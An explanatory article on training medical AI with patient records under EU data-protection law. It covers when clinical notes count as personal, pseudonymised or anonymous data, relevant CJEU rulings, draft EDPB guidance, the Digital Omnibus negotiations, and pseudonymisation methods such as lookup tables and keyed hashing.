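# Training AI on patient records under European data-protection law: anonymised and pseudonymised data

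## Patient records, AI training and the data-protection rules

Hospitals and software companies train medical AI on patient records. The main European Union law on this use is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR covers information about identifiable living people but not anonymous information. Pseudonymised data fall between the two. These are records in which a hospital has replaced names and card numbers with codes and kept the means of reversing this elsewhere. Such records are usually not anonymous, at least for the hospital, though they can look anonymous to a casual reader.

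### What a patient record holds

An electronic health record contains coded entries, images such as X-rays and scans, and free text. Coded entries come from drop-down menus, checkboxes and templates, and often use a standard vocabulary such as SNOMED CT, which gives each disease or procedure its own number. Coded entries are easy to search and count, but according to *Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?* they take time to fill in and force clinicians to fit their work to the form. Free text, or clinical text, is whatever staff write or dictate in sentences, such as progress notes, referral letters and the discharge report that sums up a hospital stay.

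*Exploring Physicians’ Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* is an interview and observation study of physicians who had moved to a more structured record system. Many of them still wrote free text whenever they could, mainly because it was flexible and quick.

Much of what doctors write in their notes never reaches the coded fields. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, measured this gap in the records of 1.8 million patients of Dutch general practitioners. They used software to extract clinical concepts (a disease, a drug, a measurement) from the notes, turned each concept into a vector, and looked for a coded entry with a similar vector in the same patient's record. Only 13% of the concepts in the notes had a coded match, while 42% of the coded entries had a match in the notes. Visits for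 depression produced almost twelve text concepts for every coded entry, compared with about one for diabetes visits.

Those percentages depend on the threshold for "similar", which the researchers set after labelling 1,764 pairs by hand, and they come from general practice, so they may not hold for hospitals. They are still better evidence than the popular figure that 80% of health-record data is unstructured, which Seinen and colleagues traced to business data. Hospital coding is also incomplete. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* cites an audit at University College London Hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which only 62% of inpatients' diagnoses appeared on the coded problem lists.

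A developer who trains only on codes misses the symptom patterns, circumstances and clinicians' reasoning recorded in notes, which, according to *Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology*, cannot be translated into codes alone. A model meant to write discharge reports also has to be trained on discharge reports. But the circumstances that make a note informative, such as the patient's job, family and where an event happened, also help a reader to recognise the patient.

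### How training works

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Training starts with a network whose numerical parameters, called weights, have random values. The developer's software feeds in a document, has the network predict each token from the ones before it, and computes a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions of tokens. This stage is called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the procedure from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of documents, such as ward notes paired with the discharge reports that doctors wrote from them. The calculation treats general medical language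 and the details of one patient in the same way.

A health system can use its own notes in pretraining or fine-tuning. Jiang, Sangwon and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained a family of models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens from the records of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. Few hospitals have records on that scale, and fine-tuning is far cheaper. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) adapted open models to the clinical domain with QLoRA, which compresses and freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones.

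In 2023, training on clinical text seemed to improve accuracy considerably. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reported that small models pretrained on clinical notes matched or beat much larger ones trained on general text. More recent evidence is narrower. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to extract facts from radiology reports. It fitted on a single consumer graphics card and matched but did not beat a leading hosted model on that one task. The advantages the researchers stress are mostly practical: patient data stay inside the institution, queries cost nothing extra, and the model does not change without notice. Models trained on synthetic reports, which the researchers regarded as shareable and non-identifiable, were less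 accurate in the same experiments. Real clinical text therefore remains worth having, though the case for it now rests on control and cost as much as on accuracy.

### An invented hospital

In this invented case, a Spanish hospital plans to fine-tune an open-weight model on 100,000 of its own discharge reports so that the model can draft summaries of hospital stays. One report describes a 47-year-old nurse from a village of 900 people, admitted on a stated date with a rare disease.

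The nurse's name and health-card number are easy to delete. They are direct identifiers, meaning that each points to one person by itself. The remaining details are harder to deal with. Age, job, village and date are indirect identifiers, which may point to one person when combined even though each fits many people. If the villagers' ages ran evenly from 0 to 80, about eleven of them would be 47, and probably no more than one or two of those would be nurses. A neighbour could probably identify the nurse without the disease or the date.

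### The GDPR's vocabulary and principles

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the nurse is a data subject, the person to whom personal data relate. Processing means doing nearly anything with such data, including collecting, storing, consulting, altering, sending and erasing them. Copying the reports to a training server, removing the names and training the model on the reports are therefore all processing. Keeping the data on a computer in the hospital may make them safer, but the regulation still applies.

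The hospital is the controller, because it decides why and how to process the reports. A cloud company that rents computing power to the hospital and acts on its instructions is a processor. If the company also used the reports to improve its own product, it would become a controller for that use, because it would be deciding the purpose. This distinction can affect whether the data legally count as personal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data-protection authorities, considers in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that data that are personal for the hospital are also personal for its processor. It also considers that an independent research institute that receives excerpts for its own purposes assesses from its own position whether they are personal.

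The GDPR does not apply to data about people who have died, and Recital 27 leaves the rules for such data to each member state. Among 100,000 discharge reports, some will concern patients who have since died. Their reports may still contain personal data about living people, such as a daughter with the same inherited disease.

Article 5 sets out the principles that a controller must respect:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a legal ground, treat people fairly and be open about the use.
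- Purpose limitation: collect data for stated purposes, and do not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes.
- Data minimisation: use no more data than the purpose requires.
- Accuracy: keep data correct, and fix or erase errors.
- Storage limitation: keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: guard against leaks, loss and damage.
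- Accountability: comply with all of this and be able to prove it.

The hospital's project raises difficulties under several of these rules. Doctors wrote the reports to treat patients, so training a model on them is further processing, meaning use for another purpose. Article 5 does not treat scientific research as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller applies the required safeguards. Data minimisation is hard to reconcile with training, because models tend to improve with more text. Processing health data also requires both a legal ground under Article 6 and an exception from the ban in Article 9.

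### Which rules outrank which

The rules on patient data come from several bodies and differ in legal force. The GDPR and Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which set up the European Health Data Space, rank highest. The GDPR is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so a Spanish hospital must obey it even if Spain passes no statute on the subject. Each regulation opens with recitals, numbered explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles but cannot create duties on their own.

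The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settles what the regulations mean, and national courts and authorities must follow its judgments. National law ranks next and applies where the GDPR leaves room for it. The GDPR gives member states fairly wide discretion over health data, because Article 9(4) allows them to keep or introduce further conditions on its use. Spain can use this discretion to regulate research on patient records, but not to adopt a narrower definition of personal data.

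EDPB guidelines do not bind courts, but they matter because the authorities that agree on them also investigate and fine. A final version carries more weight than a draft, and much of the relevant guidance is in draft. The EDPB adopted its anonymisation guidelines for public consultation on 7 July 2026, so the text may still change. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) went out for comment in January 2025, and in June 2026 the EDPB still listed them as a consultation version, with the comment period over. Guidance from a single national authority, such as Spain's Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), ranks lowest, and a CJEU judgment overrides it if the two conflict. A Spanish hospital may well read the AEPD's guidance first anyway, since the AEPD is the authority most likely to open a case against it.

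The GDPR itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included a narrower definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they had chosen to keep the existing definition. They also want to add standards for pseudonymisation and provisions on the use of personal data, including sensitive data, in AI training. The European Parliament had not settled its position by then, and the three institutions cannot start negotiating until it does. The 2016 definition still applies to the invented hospital.

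### Identifiable, pseudonymised or anonymous

Most of the hospital's obligations depend on which of three kinds of data it holds.

| Kind of data | Does the GDPR apply? | The nurse's report |
|---|---|---|
| Openly identifiable | Yes, in full | Name, card number and complete text |
| Pseudonymised | Normally yes, with some relief | A code in place of the name and number; the hospital keeps the key separately and under protection |
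| Anonymous | No | A version from which nobody could realistically pick out the nurse |

When the GDPR applies in full, compliance takes a good deal of work. According to EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, the EU's official summary, public authorities generally, and organisations whose core activity is large-scale processing of health data, must have a data protection officer. The summary also lists impact assessments for high-risk processing, notification of breaches, and people's rights to see their data and, in some cases, to have the controller erase them.

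Pseudonymisation eases these obligations but does not remove them. Article 6 lists it among the safeguards that can help show that a new use of data is compatible with the original one. The EDPB also links it to the duties to secure data and to build protection into a system from the design stage. Article 11 goes further, because a controller that can prove it cannot identify the people in its data need not answer most requests for access, correction or erasure, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The hospital in the example would struggle to prove this while it keeps the key on one of its own servers. Replacing names with codes also does not give the hospital a legal ground for training if it had none before.

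The middle row of the table includes "normally" because the same coded file can be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. Lawyers call this the relative approach. It helps some recipients, but the hospital keeps its obligations for data it can still link to patients.

Anonymous data are free of all these duties. In its draft, the EDPB tells controllers not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people in them remain identifiable, as they do in the nurse's report after the hospital has deleted only the name and card number. The EDPB also makes clear in the draft that anonymising is itself processing of personal data. It needs a legal basis under Article 6 and, for health data, an exception under Article 9. The hospital therefore has to justify its handling of the original 100,000 reports even if it trains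 the model only on an anonymous version.

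## When information counts as personal data

The hospital's coded reports are personal data if they meet the definition in Article 4(1) GDPR, "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information must relate to a person, and someone must be able to work out who that person is. If either condition fails, the information is anonymous. Under Recital 26, a controller assessing the second condition has to consider all the means that it or "another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, given objective factors such as cost, time and available technology.

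Neither provision specifies whose ability to identify someone counts. If "another person" means anybody, the nurse's coded report stays personal data in everyone's hands as long as the hospital's key exists. If it means only people who could realistically obtain both the report and a way to identify the nurse, the relative approach follows. The CJEU has adopted this narrower reading, with qualifications that bring a good deal of data back under the GDPR.

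### Information that relates to a person

Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The EDPB illustrates each in its draft anonymisation guidelines. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. A house's value relates to the owner through its purpose when a tax office uses it to set the owner's taxes. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan better routes can also show when each driver takes a break, so they relate to the drivers through their effect.

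A clinical note usually relates to other people as well as the patient. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a professional examination, the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a script related to both the candidate and the examiner, whose opinion they expressed. By the same reasoning, a doctor's remark that a patient has probably stopped taking her tablets is information about both of them. If a hospital removed every trace of the patient from a discharge report, the report would still contain the doctor's assessments and often the doctor's name.

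Aggregate data can also relate to individuals. The EDPB points out that some techniques recover information about individuals from aggregate data, and where such a technique would work, the data may relate to those people. A table that shows one case of a rare disease in a village of 900 reveals information about one person without any such technique.

### Identifiable by reasonable means

According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing that person from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. If only one person on a busy street is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them, even if many others are doing one or the other. Age, job and village can identify a nurse in the same way. A code can also be enough. If several websites send an advertising company the same code for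 the same visitor, the company can build a profile and choose adverts for that visitor without learning who they are.

The CJEU has excluded means of identification that carry only an insignificant risk in reality, because counting every conceivable means would leave almost no data anonymous. The risk is insignificant if the law prohibits the identification or if it is impossible in practice, for example because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. Data can therefore be anonymous even if the probability of identification is not zero.

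The EDPB lists several factors for assessing the probability of identification: the uniqueness and precision of the data, restrictions on access to them, the other information that someone could obtain and its price, and existing or reasonably foreseeable technology. An organisation's means include those it can hire, so if a hospital's business partner lacks the skill to re-identify patients but could easily pay a specialist to do it, the specialist's technique counts as a means available to the partner. Anonymous data become personal again once identification is no longer a remote possibility, and whoever processes them from then on is accountable for that processing. The EDPB therefore recommends periodic reassessment.

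### Four cases on whose abilities count

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites logging their visitors' internet (IP) addresses. The addresses were dynamic, meaning that an internet provider assigned a new one for each connection, so the website operator could not identify visitors from them, although the provider could. In *Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (C-582/14), the CJEU held in October 2016 that such an address was personal data for the operator if it had legal means of getting the missing information. German law appeared to provide those means after a cyberattack, when the operator could turn to the authorities, who could obtain the subscriber's details from the provider. The identifying information therefore does not have to be held by one person. But the CJEU did not say that the provider's knowledge was enough by itself, and it examined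 whether the operator could obtain that information.

*IAB Europe*, case C-604/22, concerned an association of advertising companies whose framework encodes each website visitor's consent choices in a string of characters. The string alone does not identify anyone, but combined with an IP address it can identify a particular user. IAB Europe argued that it could not combine the two itself and had no direct access to its members' data. In March 2024 the CJEU held that the string was still personal data for the association, because its members had to supply the identifying information on request. The membership rules gave IAB Europe a means of identifying users comparable to the one German law gave the website operator.

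An organisation that cannot identify anyone from its data may still come under the GDPR because of the people to whom it gives the data. In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania* (case C-319/22), decided by the CJEU in November 2023, a German association of parts dealers wanted the truck maker Scania to supply vehicle identification numbers, the codes that manufacturers give to individual vehicles. A registration certificate shows this number beside the name of the vehicle's holder, who may be a person or a company. The CJEU held that where dealers have means reasonably likely to link a number to a person, the number is personal data for the dealers and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that makes it available to them.

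The facts of *OC v Commission*, case C-479/22 P, are the closest to the nurse's situation. In 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office published a press release about a scientist in Greece whom it accused of fraud involving a research grant. The release did not name her but gave details such as her nationality, the size of the grant and the fact that her father worked at the university concerned. The General Court, the EU's lower court, thought these details insufficient to identify her. The CJEU disagreed in March 2024, finding that readers could reasonably identify her by combining the details with information on the internet. As the EDPB notes, those readers included investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average person. A hospital that publishes an account of an unusual case should expect similar readers.

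### The coded comments in *EDPS v SRB*

In all four cases the CJEU examined what particular people could do with the data, but none involved data that a controller had deliberately coded before sharing them. The Court considered such data in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which it decided on 4 September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular Español into resolution on 7 June 2017. It wrote down or converted the bank's capital instruments and sold the bank. The SRB later had to decide whether to compensate the shareholders and creditors, and it invited them to comment on its preliminary decision and on a valuation by the consulting firm Deloitte of whether they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), people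 first registered with proof of identity and ownership, and those who qualified received a personal link to an online form with seven questions. The system gave each comment a random 33-digit code, and the SRB staff who read the comments could not see the registration data or the key linking it to the codes.

The SRB received 23,822 comments, most of them duplicates, from 2,855 people. In June 2019 it gave a limited number of Deloitte staff access to 1,104 comments about the valuation on a secure server. These carried the codes but no names, and Deloitte never had access to the registration database. The SRB had created the codes for audit, so it could prove in court, if necessary, that it had considered each comment.

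The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, received five complaints that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. In 2020 the EDPS found that the comments were pseudonymised personal data, that Deloitte was a recipient of them, and that the SRB should have told people this. Given the SRB's safeguards, it took no corrective action. The SRB still sued, arguing that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands, so it had not sent anyone personal data and had no recipient to disclose.

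The General Court agreed with the SRB in April 2023 and annulled the decision on two grounds. It held that the EDPS should have examined the content, purpose and effect of the comments instead of presuming that opinions relate to the people who express them. It also held that the EDPS should have examined whether Deloitte could identify who wrote them. The EDPS appealed with the support of the EDPB, while the European Commission supported the SRB.

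The case arose under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, which applies to EU institutions in place of the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the EU noted that the two regulations define personal data in essentially identical terms and that courts must interpret the definitions in the same way. The Court's reasoning therefore also applies to hospitals covered by the GDPR.

The Court agreed with the EDPS that the comments related to their authors. It reasoned that a personal opinion expresses a person's thinking and is therefore "necessarily closely linked" to that person. Nobody disputed that the comments expressed their authors' views, so the EDPS did not need to examine the point further.

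The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the broadest argument of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), that pseudonymised data are always personal data for everyone because information that can undo the coding exists somewhere. The EDPS relied on the words "another person" and on the law's aim of a high level of protection. The Court replied that the law requires an examination of whether the person is identifiable, and that the test of reasonable means would have no practical effect if the mere existence of a key were enough to make data personal. It read "another person" as referring only to people who have or may have access to those means. It added that some duties, such as informing people about the use of their data, make no sense for an organisation that cannot identify them.

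The Court set two conditions for the comments to fall outside the definition for Deloitte, so the ruling does not create a general exemption for coded data. Deloitte must be unable to lift the protective measures during any processing under its control. The measures must also actually prevent Deloitte from attributing the comments to their authors by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. Not having the key satisfies the first condition. The second depends on what the text itself reveals, and clinical text tends to fail it.

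The Court of Justice of the EU also answered an objection from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which feared that organisations could share, publish or export pseudonymised data without restriction once the data counted as anonymous for a recipient. Citing *Scania*, the Court held that a recipient's inability to identify anyone has no bearing on whether the data are personal in a later transfer. If it "cannot be ruled out" that the next recipient has reasonable means of attributing the data to people, for example by cross-checking, the data are personal for that transfer and for everything the next recipient does with them.

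### Why the controller's view decides the duty to inform

The SRB won the argument about coded data in general but lost the case. The provision at issue requires a controller to tell people about the recipients of their data "at the time when personal data are obtained". At that time the SRB had the comments and could identify every author, and Deloitte had not yet seen them. The Court of Justice of the EU concluded that for this duty the test applies at the time of collection and from the controller's point of view, so it did not matter whether Deloitte could identify anyone a few months later.

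People need to know who may receive their data to decide whether to provide it and to defend their rights against a recipient later. Consent without that information may be invalid. If the duty to inform them depended on the recipient's ability to identify them, nobody could check whether the controller had complied until after the transfer, when it would be too late to refuse.

The Court set aside the General Court's judgment and ruled on the SRB's main argument itself, holding that the comments were personal data for the purpose of this duty. It sent a remaining complaint about good administration back to the General Court. It did not decide whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte, because the answer could no longer affect its ruling. The judgment establishes that pseudonymised data can be anonymous for a recipient, but it gives no example of such a recipient.

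Article 13 GDPR contains the same duty for data that a hospital collects from its patients. A hospital that expects to share coded reports with researchers should therefore mention the researchers in its privacy notice, even if it is confident that they cannot identify anyone. It is less clear how the duty applies to reports collected before the project was conceived, because the ruling concerned what the SRB should have said when it collected the data. For a new purpose, Article 13 separately requires notice before the further processing begins.

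### Three recipients of the same reports

Suppose the hypothetical hospital replaces the names and card numbers in its 100,000 discharge reports with codes and keeps the key. It then sends the same coded file to an independent research institute, a cloud company and a firm that trades in health data.

**The institute** works independently, so what matters is whether it can identify patients itself. It does not have the key, but the nurse's report still contains all the indirect identifiers, and a web search or a colleague from the area might be enough to recognise her. The EDPB's draft describes a similar transfer, but the excerpts in its example do not allow identification by themselves. To achieve the same, the hospital would have to remove or blur much of the detail for every patient, because the EDPB treats a file as personal data if even some of the people in it remain identifiable,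 unless the holder separates their records and handles them apart from the rest.

The EDPB advises against relying on an argument the institute might make, that its researchers have no interest in who the nurse is. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people also identify others by accident or because circumstances force them to. A researcher from the village could recognise the nurse without trying. The EDPB does accept a more objective version of the argument, in which the assessor compares the value of re-identified data with the cost and risk of obtaining them.

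The institute could also sign a contract that forbids re-identification, as research agreements usually do. The EDPB gives such a ban less weight than a legal one. If a law prohibits a means of identification, one can generally assume that people will obey and exclude that means from the assessment. Evidence can rebut this assumption, for example evidence that nobody enforces the ban, that people gain from breaking it, or that people have broken it in comparable situations. The assumption does not apply to a contractual ban, because the parties can revise or ignore it. A contractual ban can support technical measures if it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable, but it cannot replace them.

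In *IAB Europe*, an association's internal rules were enough to make data personal because they gave it a right to demand information, which is a real means of identification. A promise not to use such a means, by contrast, leaves it in place. A clause entitling the institute to ask the hospital for patients' identities, for example to arrange follow-up interviews, could therefore do more to make the file personal than a confidentiality clause does to make it anonymous.

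**The cloud company** may be even less able than the institute to identify the nurse, since it only supplies computing power and its staff need never open the file. The data are still personal for the company under the EDPB's rule for processors, which prevents controllers from escaping the GDPR by outsourcing. The company therefore needs a processing contract with the hospital and must follow the hospital's instructions, keep the data secure and report breaches.

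The EDPB infers this rule from the aims of the GDPR, and the CJEU has not confirmed it. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EDPS pointed out that Deloitte worked under contract for the SRB, but the Court decided the appeal without examining that argument. The rule still looks likely to survive, because a company can secure a server or report a breach without knowing whose data are on it. A cloud company could quote the Court's remark that some duties make no sense for an organisation that cannot identify anyone, but that remark concerned the duty to inform people.

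**The data trader** cannot identify the nurse either, but it intends to license the file to customers, including a health insurer. The insurer can match the reports against its claims, which contain admission dates and diagnoses. Under *Scania*, the file is personal data for the insurer and indirectly for the trader. The EDPB's rule covers cases where the holder is reasonably likely to be able to transfer the data and one cannot rule out that the recipient has reasonable means of identification. The data are then personal for the transfer and for the recipient's use of them, and indirectly for the holder that makes the transfer.

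The second step is demanding. For the institute, the hospital needs to show only that the risk of identification is insignificant. The "cannot be ruled out" test for the trader's customers seems stricter, and neither the Court nor the EDPB has explained how the two standards fit together. The trader would have trouble ruling out identification by customers it has yet to find. The hospital could reduce the risk by keeping the reports on its own system and letting the trader run approved analyses there, without being able to export records. A clause against resale would help much less, since it is again only a contract.

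### The dispute over rewriting the definition

The European Commission had supported the SRB in court, and less than three months after the judgment it proposed to write the relative approach into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would have added three statements to Article 4(1). Information would not be personal for everyone merely because someone can identify the person it concerns. It would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify that person by means it is reasonably likely to use, and it would not become personal for that organisation merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person. A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission set criteria, in implementing acts, for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations.

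The argument for doing this is legal certainty. An institute that wrongly believes its file is anonymous is processing health data without an exception under Article 9, and it must currently work out its position from a recital and a line of judgments that depend on their facts. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, argues for a binding rule. It criticises a recurring tendency to treat purely hypothetical means of identification as legally relevant. The article welcomes the Council's draft, by June, telling controllers to consider their "actual" capabilities, but this wording appears only in a recital, which is not binding.

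In a joint opinion in early 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS objected to the Commission's proposed definition of personal data. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that they wanted a definition that "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", and thought the Commission's negative wording was likely to increase uncertainty. They also objected to Article 41a, arguing that deciding what is no longer personal data means deciding the scope of the law, which the Commission should not do by implementing act. According to White, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

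The first two statements are close to what the CJEU held in *EDPS v SRB*. The objection about narrowing is strongest against the third. In *Scania* the Court had held that data can indirectly become personal for the holder because of the people it makes them available to, and it later relied on that holding to answer the EDPB's fear of unrestricted sharing. The Commission's text would have removed much of that answer. The insurer in the example would still have had to comply with the GDPR, but the trader could have argued that it had no duties when it sold the file. The text would also probably have added less certainty than supporters hoped, because an institute would still have had to find out what it could realistically do with the nurse's report.

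Member states deleted both the proposed new definition of personal data and Article 41a in their first compromise text, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In national comments from March, compiled in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France was pleased to keep the current definition as the CJEU had most recently interpreted it. Poland also welcomed the deletion but remained open to addressing the subject another way.

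In April the Council's presidency then circulated a draft article on pseudonymisation, separate from the definition of personal data. A general agreement was due in June, but eight countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a notice from the Czech technology association AAVIT. The member states reached their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

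That position keeps the words of Article 4(1) and adds an Article 25a on pseudonymisation. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade-press article, summarises the new provision. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If the third party passed the data to someone who can, it would again be processing personal data. Organisations that process data on another's behalf would always stay under the GDPR, and the EDPB would explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

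On that summary, Article 25a would mostly codify what the CJEU and the EDPB already hold. The institute, the cloud company and the trader would stay roughly where they are now, and the rule about processors would have a firmer basis than the EDPB's reading of the GDPR's aims. The Council leaves the detailed guidance to the EDPB, whereas the Commission had wanted to set criteria itself. Both sides can still object. Rudl says the definition is only ostensibly unchanged, because the new rules on pseudonymisation are meant to make AI training easier, while supporters of the Commission's text did not get their change to Article 4(1).

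The European Parliament has an equal say with the Council, and its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in October that the two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagreed widely. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejected any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wanted real deregulation and easier use of data. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

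## What makes data pseudonymised

Article 4(5) GDPR still defines pseudonymisation while the European Parliament works out its position. To pseudonymise a discharge report under this definition, a hospital must replace the patient's name with a code, deal with anything else in the report that could identify the patient, and protect any information that would link the code back to the name. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, which only requires replacing the name.

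### The definition in Article 4(5)

To pseudonymise data, the controller must process them so that nobody can tie them to a particular person without additional information. It must also keep that information separately and take technical and organisational measures to stop anyone from tying the data to a person.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025* define attributing data to someone as establishing that the data relate to that person, or linking them to other information that could identify the person. This applies to the whole record, so if the nurse's report has a code but still gives her age, job and village, the hospital has not pseudonymised it with respect to a colleague who would recognise her from those details.

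The additional information is usually a table that matches codes to patients, or a cryptographic key. The EDPB also counts the original records if the controller still has them, and a hospital nearly always does because it needs them to treat people. Even if the hospital destroys the table, an employee with access to both the coded and original reports could match them by their wording. Some additional information is outside the hospital, such as a patient's posts on social media. The hospital cannot restrict access to those posts, so it has to change the report until they no longer reveal who the patient is.

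A single organisation can keep the information separately. For example, the hospital's records department can hold the table on a system that the model-training team cannot log in to. Two folders that the same analyst can open would not be enough. Spanish law requires this kind of separation for some health research.

### Encryption, masking and anonymisation

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read them. If the hospital encrypts a whole discharge report, nobody can train an ordinary language model on it until somebody decrypts it, which also restores the patient's name. Pseudonymisation leaves the clinical content readable and hides only the patient's identity. People confuse the two partly because the hospital can make a patient's code by encrypting just the identity number.

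Masking means deleting or blacking out names. Other details, such as a patient's village or job, stay in the record and could still identify the patient, even though masking can look safer than coding because it leaves no code to trace back.

Anonymisation must meet a stricter standard than pseudonymisation. A controller that pseudonymises data chooses whom to guard against, but anonymous data must withstand every means of identification that is reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB warns that erasing the key does not by itself make pseudonymised data anonymous. The data must also meet the conditions for anonymity.

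### Random codes and a lookup table

With a lookup table, the hospital's software generates a random code the first time it processes an identity number, checks that the code is not already in use, and stores the pair in the table. When the number appears again, the software finds the row and reuses the code. The code has no mathematical connection to the number, so nobody can calculate one from the other.

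The codes need to be random. In *Cryptographic Foundations of Pseudonymisation for Personal Data Protection*, Limniotis (2026) accepts that numbering people 1, 2, 3 is a form of pseudonymisation. But if the hospital numbers patients as they arrive, anyone who knows roughly when the nurse first came in can narrow down her code.

The drawback is that the table has a row for every patient and is also personal data, so the hospital has to protect it for as long as it exists. But according to the EDPB, the method is less vulnerable to advances in code-breaking, which matters for records that must stay protected for decades.

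### Hashing a Spanish identity number

A hospital can calculate the code from the identity number each time instead of storing a table. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any input into an output of fixed length. AEPD's *Introducción al hash como técnica de seudonimización de datos personales* (2019) illustrates this with SHA-256, a common hash function. The word "Hola" is 32 bits long and a PDF of *Don Quixote* is more than eight million, yet both produce a hash of 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change gives a completely different one. There is no practical way to run the function backwards.

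An attacker can recover a Spanish identity number (DNI) without reversing the hash, because there are few enough possible numbers to try them all. A DNI consists of eight digits and a letter, and eight digits allow only 100 million combinations. The letter adds no more, because a fixed list assigns it according to the remainder when the eight-digit number is divided by 23. For 12345678 the remainder is 14, which always gives Z.

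The attacker starts at 00000000, adds the correct letter, calculates the hash and stores it beside the number, then repeats this for every number up to 99999999. At a billion hashes a second, which a single modern graphics card can exceed, hashing the whole list takes a tenth of a second. The hashes take up about 3.2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The attacker then looks up each code from the hospital's file in the list and reads off the DNI. Someone who already knows the nurse's DNI can find her record by calculating a single hash.

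The AEPD made the same point with telephone numbers, using a much slower machine. Spain's largest mobile operator had fewer than 20 million lines, so a desktop computer computing a million hashes a second could hash them all in under 20 seconds. At that speed the DNI list would take 100 seconds. The length of the hash makes no difference in either case, because the attacker searches the possible inputs.

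Slower hash functions help a little. The EDPB advises controllers who pseudonymise data with hash functions to choose ones designed for passwords, such as argon2, which are deliberately slow. If each calculation took a tenth of a second, hashing the DNI list would take about 116 days on one processor, but less than three hours on a thousand.

Keyed hashing defeats the attack by combining the DNI with a secret key. Without the key, the attacker cannot calculate any entry in the list. The key has to be hard to guess. The EDPB contrasts a random string of 20 letters and digits with a key that is the date on which the controller ran the procedure. An attacker who assumes a date in the past ten years has about 3,650 keys to try on 100 million numbers, which takes six minutes at a billion hashes a second. The random string has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, counting capitals and small letters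 separately, and trying them all at the same speed would take more than 20 billion billion years.

Limniotis classes keyed hashing as irreversible even for the key holder, who can check whether a given identifier matches a code but cannot turn the code back into the identifier. For DNIs this distinction hardly matters, because the key holder can check all 100 million of them in a tenth of a second. A stolen key is therefore as damaging as a stolen table. The EDPB concludes that controllers must also guard against unauthorised use of the key, since an intruder who can submit identity numbers to the coding system can build a table without seeing the key. It suggests limiting and logging requests.

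Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, and Limniotis also differ on what happens when the hospital destroys the key. Limniotis regards the link as lost. The AEPD argues that when one key has coded many records, the key remains implicit in the results, because only the right key would turn all of them into valid identifiers. In theory the AEPD is right, but trying every possible key would take longer than the age of the universe if the key was well chosen. The AEPD's caution makes more sense for weak keys and for undiscovered flaws in the algorithm.

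### Giving the key to someone else

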